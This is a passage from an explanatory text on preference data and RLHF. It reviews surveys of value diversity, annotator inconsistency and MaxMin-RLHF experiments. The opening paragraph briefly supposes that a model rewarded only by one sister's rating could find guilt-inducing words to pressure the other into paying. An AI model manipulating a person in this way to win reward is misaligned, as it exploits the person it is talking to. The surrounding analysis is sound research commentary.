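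More capable models should make fewer mistakes about what Clare thinks. But if the reward depends only on Ruth's rating, training gives the model no incentive to use that understanding to help Clare. The model could even use it against her, for example by finding the words most likely to make her feel guilty enough to pay.

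## Surveys of what people prefer and what models produce

Ruth, Clare and their ratings are fictional, but since 2023 several teams have asked real people which answers they prefer and compared those preferences with what models write. The critique of RLHF depends on people wanting noticeably different things from a chatbot. If the critique is correct, trained models will offer a narrower range of answers than people want.

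### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) at Meta ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people for them in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel tips and a wedding toast, and "Help me talk to my mom."

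Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked the best of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download. The same model wrote the other three when instructed to reflect different values. Two of these were at opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced between them. The researchers selected and labelled these three answers by hand.

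For 70% of the prompts, the researchers used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions.

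Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their answers, with a secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, the opposite answer as 0, and the balanced answer as 0.5. In all five countries the scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The distributions were similar across countries, perhaps because the prompts were so ordinary. Building a separate model for each country would therefore leave most of this disagreement in place.

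Chance accounts for some of the spread. About seven of each person's 20 prompts concerned each of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues left out cases where someone chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on one dimension rests on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the labelled answers to three prompts would have a 37% chance of scoring a third or lower and the same chance of scoring two thirds or higher. The scores of many such people would also cluster around the middle and spread into every quadrant. People in the survey did choose differently, but we can't tell from the scatter of scores how much of the difference comes from lasting values.

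The default answer's popularity also complicates the comparison with models. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four answers. People may also have liked it because it answered the question without a forced expression of values. When they included these choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country stayed on the survival side, and scores on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension remained balanced.

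### Conversations that people start themselves

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants write their own questions, whereas those in the Meta survey judged answers to other people's. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from 75 countries, including samples meant to mirror the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their background and what they wanted from an AI model. They then had up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

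In PRISM, up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the top-rated model. PRISM therefore records who made each judgement and how strongly they felt, both of which the standard loss leaves out.

Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should be aligned with their values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

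The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people also reordered the leading models. Participants also asked about different topics, and a model may be better at some than others. But differences persisted when people had asked essentially the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

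In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared beside three others picked at random, compared with 25% if all the models had been equally popular. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone's preferences in a population. That is plausible, but a participant could prefer another model because it happened to write a better reply, and a later reanalysis has questioned how consistent the ratings are. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered a reply's score, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could reflect values, taste, the quality of the reply or chance.

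PRISM also provides some evidence of how the choice of raters affects which model is selected. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a group of participants, chose the model that this group rated highest, and measured how well everyone else liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. When 100 white Americans chose, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative 100 did, even though the average rating across the population was slightly higher.

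### How much the models' answers vary

To compare models with people, Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 models from several companies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which way each answer leaned relative to the balanced answer that participants had seen. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values.

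The researchers then took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. They made up 41% of the total, which is the basis for the claim that the models' answers align with only 41% of human preferences. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike what the models wrote. Many of them may have chosen the default answer to most prompts, and those choices did not count towards their scores. Each model's score was also an average over all the prompts, so the models' scores varied much less by chance than the people's did.

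The direction of the lean is harder to dismiss, because 21 models from competing companies shared it. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

Models also resemble one another on questions that have little to do with values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity between lists, where 1 is the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the identical motto for a self-help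 page. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly replied that time is a river.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues found 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same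 request.

Neither team had a comparison with people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so may be faithfully copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected most of the crowd workers had used a language model.

A shortage of metaphors is also weak evidence that models fail people with different values. Another part of *Artificial Hivemind* is more relevant to RLHF. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements of models' answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely where annotators disagreed or considered the answers about equally good. Some of this drop is expected, because answers with nearly equal average ratings leave little variation to predict, so even a good reward model will show a weak correlation. But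 Jiang and colleagues also report that current reward models give clearly different scores to equally good answers. Training on those scores will teach the policy to favour one answer for no good reason.

### Preferences that annotators cannot express

If models lean one way by default, the comparisons developers collect will lean the same way. Developers usually obtain candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. Suppose all four drafts for Ruth gently ask what Clare can manage. An annotator who wanted a blunt demand and one who hates bluntness will both pick the best-written gentle draft. Their labels agree, so the reward model learns nothing about their disagreement over bluntness.

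Zhang and colleagues found that, in sets of four answers drawn in the usual way, at least one answer expressed traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, 15% would mean that about one answer in 25 was traditional. A developer would then need about 23 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer.

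Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. They call the technique negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes a second answer of that kind less likely.

They then tested whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers:

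- answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave in separate runs;
- PRISM's original answers from 21 models;
- answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together under the instruction to be diverse.

GPT-4o, instead of human annotators, chose the answer that best expressed one of four types of values, such as traditional values. The researchers repeated this for each type and trained two Llama models on the results. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a form of reinforcement learning. They also tried showing the model ten examples in its prompt.

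With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the deliberately diverse candidates, they did so in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. PRISM's answers from 21 models worked no better than ordinary answers from a single model.

This test used a single, consistent annotator, so pooling different people's preferences did not cause the problem. Fitting a separate reward for each group would not solve it if the groups had all chosen from the same narrow set of responses. Because the same annotator labelled the training data and graded the results, the test shows that models can learn these broad leanings, but not that real people would like the trained models better.

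Published preference data also seem to contain few contrasts in values. In an early audit, *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 and two other datasets. They labelled 6,501 of Anthropic's examples by hand, using seven categories of value, and trained a classifier to label the rest. In the hand-labelled sample, 37% of examples concerned seeking information, 31% concerned wisdom or knowledge, and only 3% concerned justice and the rights of people or animals. Across the whole dataset, the chosen and rejected texts had almost identical profiles. Wisdom or knowledge accounted for 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both.

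The method could hardly have detected a link between annotators' choices and values, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists. The labels often describe what the user wanted. For example, a question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as seeking information. In Anthropic's data, the chosen and rejected texts usually share everything except the last reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the reply that differed.

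In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) checked more directly whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on a contested topic. In Anthropic's dataset and in UltraFeedback, another popular collection, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed more in length, tone and style.

Models can often produce other answers when asked. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. So the range of a model's default answers understates what it can write. This extra range is more useful to a developer collecting data than to a user who doesn't know what to ask for.

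Zhang and colleagues used their technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could use this overlap to look for majority cycles in real preferences.

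### Before and after alignment training

Surveys of finished models show that their answers are narrow, but not why. Comparing a model before and after alignment training gives better evidence of the cause. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. They compared the probability a model assigned to each option with the share of people who had chosen it. Models that had only learned to predict text generally came closer to the human distribution than their aligned versions, which concentrated probability on fewer options.

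This fits the mathematics of the two kinds of training. A model that learns to predict text does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so if writers divide 60–40 on a question, the model should too. RLHF rewards the model for high-scoring answers. In the first example of the two sisters, this turned the same 60–40 split into 98–2 with $\beta = 10$. Bhatia and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 that link preference training to less variety in words and ideas.

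However, a model may spread its probability over all the options before alignment because it hardly understands the question, and on a divisive question this would look much like public opinion. Comparing the model before and after alignment training also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning, which developers usually apply first.

Bhatia and colleagues separated them by testing models repeatedly during training. They asked four small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly. When a Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first tenth of training. When the same model learned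 from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points instead. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback then made little further difference, though "little" is debatable. With PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of supportive answers by 5 points on abortion and 20 points on climate change.

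To test whether the data were limiting the effect of preference training, Bhatia and colleagues had another language model write pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO now raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points when the labels favoured support. PPO hardly changed the model's stances whichever side the labels favoured, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances a great deal, but how much depends on the data, the algorithm and the strength of the penalty.

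These results make it hard to attribute the narrow range of the 21 models in the Meta survey, or of the models in *Artificial Hivemind*, to RLHF alone, but RLHF may still have contributed. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so a new model that imitates them may inherit the effects of another company's preference training. Jiang and colleagues list the text used for initial training, alignment, memorisation and contamination from other models' output among the possible causes. The shift in some models' values in Hindi could reflect either the Hindi text they learned from or alignment training that was mostly in English and carried over poorly. Identifying the cause in a commercial model would require copies of it from each stage of training, which companies rarely release.

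### When several answers are acceptable

People who choose different answers may not be in conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose answer B and 40 choose answer A, but 35 of those 40 would be content with B. If annotators report only which answer is better, the survey records the same 60–40 split as it would if all 40 found B unacceptable. Yet giving everyone B would disappoint 5 people in the first case and 40 in the second.

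In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed Malaysian participants three answers to a prompt about local life, on topics including religion, language and work, and asked whether each answer was acceptable. Participants could accept all three or none. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people who judged them. Individuals accepted more than one answer 70% of the time.

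Some of the accepted answers reflected different but compatible views of the same question. When the question was about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business habits. The paper illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Annotators can therefore choose different dates without holding different values.

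The study is small, with 20 participants in the final sample, and the 79% mostly reflects how lenient they were. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The leniency is itself a finding, because a forced choice would have hidden it, but the evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints has to come from participants' written reasons.

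Chua and colleagues argue that RLHF discards acceptable answers by keeping only a winner. This is true when a developer stores one winning answer per prompt, but a reward model scores every answer, and whether the trained model still produces the runners-up depends largely on $\beta$. The same evidence is also a partial defence of RLHF, because if most people would accept the winning answer, a model that always gives it loses variety but serves few users badly. The ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* also support this defence, since the answers' average ratings were often similar even though individuals often favoured different answers.

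How far this defence applies depends on who is accepting the reply. The Malaysian participants judged replies to a question on a screen and had nothing to lose if someone took the advice. An onlooker might accept both of Ruth's drafts to Clare, while Clare, who would have to find the £450, might accept only one or neither.

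## Repeated ratings by the same person

Most surveys of what people want from a chatbot ask each person each question once, so they can't show how many would choose the same way a week later. Widely used RLHF datasets also rarely contain two judgements of the same answer by the same person. The evidence on consistency therefore comes from older opinion research, accidental repeats and a few recent experiments.

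### Unstable answers in older surveys

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960 often gave different answers to the same questions. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the debate that followed. The correlation between a person's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Converse doubted that voters had changed their minds, because public opinion as a whole had hardly moved and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Real changes should accumulate, so the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

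Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest have none and answer at random. If 60 out of 100 people have a fixed opinion and 40 answer at random, about 20 will change sides between two interviews, and another 20 will repeat their answer by chance. The model predicts that people who change sides once will answer at random the next time. This prediction matched the answers to one question, about electric power and housing, almost perfectly and came close on the others.

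The test is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that any two of the three interviews agree equally often. Anyone who is inconsistent gives one answer that differs from the other two, and it is equally likely to be the first, second or third. Half of those who switch between the first two interviews will therefore repeat their second answer in the third, whatever made them switch. The same pattern would appear if everybody had a real opinion but sometimes expressed it badly. Achen (1975) defended that view in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

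Smith thinks there is no sharp line between attitudes and non-attitudes, but that many people do hide the fact that they have no opinion. Offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points.

In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. Someone may also choose gamble A over gamble B but give B the higher value when asked to put a number on each. Developers could therefore learn different things about the same answers depending on whether they collect choices or ratings.

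A constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues, who applied this research to RLHF, accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means A scores about 1.1 points higher than B. A person with a non-attitude picks A half the time and has no preference to learn, but a single label can't distinguish the two people.

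### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM's participants scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write requests ranging from benign to plainly dangerous. They selected 150, most of them borderline, and asked 100 people to rate how harmful each was from 0 to 100.

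Neither team had set out to retest its participants, so Ghafouri and colleagues paired prompts that were close in meaning and had been rated by the same person. They measured closeness with a similarity score like the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, requiring at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's rate |
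|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The pooled rate weights every pair equally, while the median weights every person equally. Suppose one person has 80 pairs, 5 of them inconsistent, and four others each have 5 pairs, 3 of them inconsistent. The pooled rate is 17%, but the median person's rate is 60%.

The gap in PRISM probably has another cause. According to an appendix, an earlier draft had found an inconsistent pair for only 27% of PRISM annotators, which would make the median rate zero. The 56.4% more likely comes from a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. In that larger analysis, the rate is 54.0% at a prompt similarity of 0.6 and 54.8% for identical prompts, so differences between the prompts are unlikely to explain it. More likely, the analysis matched ratings by prompt even though participants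 were scoring replies, and PRISM showed them up to four replies to the same prompt. Someone who gives a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 isn't contradicting herself, so the 56.4% is poor evidence that a typical annotator is inconsistent.

In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. Some difference in scores was to be expected for these four pairs, and they supplied more than half of the differences above 15 points. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear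 reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Wording does seem to sway some people a good deal, but three pairs are too few to show how often this happens in general.

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores, on separate occasions, to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by probable cause.

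| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

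The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. The classification also depends on their judgement. They called all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores.

Some of these ratings may also have changed because participants judged each reply against the others on the screen. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to the original study, the PRISM slider hid the numbers, which may have encouraged these comparisons. The same greeting might score 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a warmer one. A reward model fitted to comparisons uses only which reply was preferred, and that can stay the same when the scores change. Even so,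 a 10 for a harmless greeting seems more likely to reflect a mistake or indifference than an opinion.

### Asking exactly the same question again

Experiments that repeat questions by design give better estimates. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over up to ten sessions in two weeks. On comparisons that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time. When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, people in the larger of the two studies, which had 82 recruits, did so 1% of the time or less. That study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks explain little of the instability.

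Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar range, 6% to 20%, among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Answers were less stable when a comparison involved more trade-offs. Disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person thus tend to occur on the same hard questions, where developers most need reliable labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test closer to RLHF. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% if they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

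Very different populations could produce the 68% figure. If 36% of people had fixed preferences and the other 64% guessed each time, 68% would give the same answer twice. The result would be the same if everyone had a real preference and expressed it correctly 80% of the time, which is the kind of noise the Bradley–Terry model is meant to handle. Asking the same question in ten sessions would help distinguish the two, because about 36% of the first population would never change their answer, compared with 11% of the second.

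People are more consistent on some other kinds of question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. The instability therefore isn't simply a general inability to use rating scales, although some ratings could still have changed by a point, which matters on a five-point scale.

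### Removing inconsistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects the collective verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues went back to PluriHarms and calculated a ratio for each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings of prompts on theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}.$$

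A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to rate more leniently, and that removing them flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

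This calculation uses no repeated ratings. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful their prompts were, so a careful annotator should give different scores within a theme. Suppose two annotators each rate six prompts about weapons and six about office gossip, with half of each set mild and half severe. One gives every weapons prompt 90 and every gossip prompt 10, for a ratio of 0. The other gives severe prompts 90 and mild ones 10 on both themes, for a ratio of about 1.1. The second annotator looks no more consistent than someone scoring at random, even though both follow a clear rule. The link with leniency may partly reflect this difference, since a lenient annotator may reserve high scores for the worst prompts on each theme.

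The 18.6% figure should also be read with caution. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts. Seventeen verdicts flipped when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11% of the 150 prompts, so the 18.6% either adds the two counts or is based on fewer prompts. A changed verdict also isn't necessarily a better one. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a trained model, and they call this an open question.

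Filtering can help pluralistic alignment, although the two are partly in tension. Suppose that in the case of the two sisters, 40 annotators firmly prefer answer B, 20 firmly prefer A, and 40 guess. If the guesses divide evenly, the labels will split 60–40 in favour of B. A model built to match that split will give A 40% of the time, although only a third of the people with an opinion prefer it. A personalised reward model fitted to one of the guessers will learn a preference that person doesn't have. Removing the guessers would correct both errors.

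But some of those 40 may be torn between honesty and family peace rather than indifferent. They might be happiest with an answer that sets out both considerations, and a filter would give their uncertainty no weight. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency ratio, so filtering on it may not single out a particular social group. But filtering would still remove more of the lenient judges and so shift the result towards one side of a dispute about values.

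Developers already remove annotators for other reasons. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that pursuing high agreement eliminates people with divergent views. *ARTICLE* (2024) instead proposes judging annotators by how consistent they are with themselves, which keeps unusual but coherent opinions. That seems the better filter if a developer must have one. Giving uncertain labels less weight, or letting annotators say they are unsure, would lose less information than removing a person.

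Ghafouri and colleagues consider several defences of current practice, including the claim that the inconsistencies come from inattention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but a person who passes a check can still lose concentration later.

Another defence is that a richer noise model could give each annotator and each question its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist, but they think a single noise model would not distinguish between cases that need different treatment. A developer should discard an answer that reflects no opinion, but improve the question if its wording produced the answer. They also argue that ordinary noise would not skew towards leniency, though this argument depends on how reliable their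 inconsistency ratio is.

Defenders also say that errors average out over a large dataset. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much error a reward model can tolerate by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's preference data. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% for a small model and 33% for a larger one halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%, and people waver most on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in each group, whereas people who waver would reverse only some of them.

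Cost is a weaker objection. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250.

### Passing instability and lasting change

A developer should average over a passing mood but update the labels after a lasting change of values. Two interviews can't separate the two, but three can under simple assumptions. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real opinions, and let $s$ be the correlation between a person's real opinions in successive interviews. The observed correlations are then

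$$r_{12}=r_{23}=\rho s,\qquad r_{13}=\rho s^2.$$

If all three correlations are 0.5, then $s=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so the question is unreliable but opinions haven't moved. If the correlation between the first and third interviews is only 0.4, then $s=0.8$ and $\rho=0.625$, which indicates some real change. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* uses statistical models to separate unreliability from real change in American election surveys. The results suggest that political attitudes are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood. People aged 66 to 83 also gave less consistent answers, but this was due to more random error rather than more attitude change.

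In the kidney experiment, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model of each participant's choices in every session. Agreement between a participant's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), which hints at real change even within two weeks. Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and it isn't possible to tell which from their choices alone.

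Annotation can also teach people. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different people. Annotators who learn from the task will change some of their labels, so a developer who penalises every change will also penalise improvement.

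There is little evidence about how consistent a person's ratings are over months. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places the second time but labelled the segments differently. The study covers one reader interpreting literature, so it is weak evidence about moral preferences.

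Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants about two years after the original study and linked their new answers to their old ones, including what they said they wanted from a chatbot. Such data could show whether these general wishes last longer than scores for particular replies. Asking people whether they still agree with their earlier answers would be a weaker test than asking the original questions again. Wu showed 50 annotators the reply they had just rejected, under a heading saying that they had chosen it, and asked them to explain their choice. The annotators failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This shows that people will readily accept, and even defend, a preference they never expressed, but it doesn't prove that their original choices were arbitrary, because they could no longer see both replies.

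Using AI can change a person's preferences. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person for their next such conversation. The experiments measured this choice immediately afterwards, so the effect could have been brief. A consistency check would flag these people as unreliable, although they may have discovered that they like sharing their emotions with an AI.

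## Training experiments with one reward and with several

Repeated ratings can help distinguish a wavering annotator from one with a firm but unusual opinion, but they don't show how either annotator's feedback affects the trained model. To test this, researchers train a model on combined feedback from people who want different things, then compare it with a model trained by a method that preserves the differences. When Zhang and colleagues tested diverse candidate answers in training, they used a single consistent annotator, so their experiment didn't address this question.

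### A minority among the annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a pooled reward must misrepresent a small and unusual group, and they also looked for this misrepresentation in trained models. They first used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. In the mixed data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred the more positive of two texts and 20% preferred the shorter one. Training on the pooled reward produced very positive texts that were longer than the minority wanted.

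MaxMin-RLHF, an alternative to training with a single reward model, starts by sorting annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and gives each one its own reward model, then assigns each annotator to the group whose model makes her recorded choices most probable. Suppose one model gives her three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a product of 0.34, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for a product of 0.12. She goes into the first model's group. The developer then refits each model to its group's labels and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

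The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group $u$ with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise it. GPT-2 trained this way wrote texts that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive text suited both groups.

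For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and simulated the annotators with GPT-4. They created three pairs of groups with contrasting tastes in style, such as concise or detailed answers. For one of the pairs, the table below shows how well a pooled reward predicted each group's choices. It also shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over all three pairs.

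| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, A outnumbers B 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Even when Group B supplied a third of the annotators, the pooled reward predicted its choices no better than chance, and training made the model slightly worse by Group B's standards.

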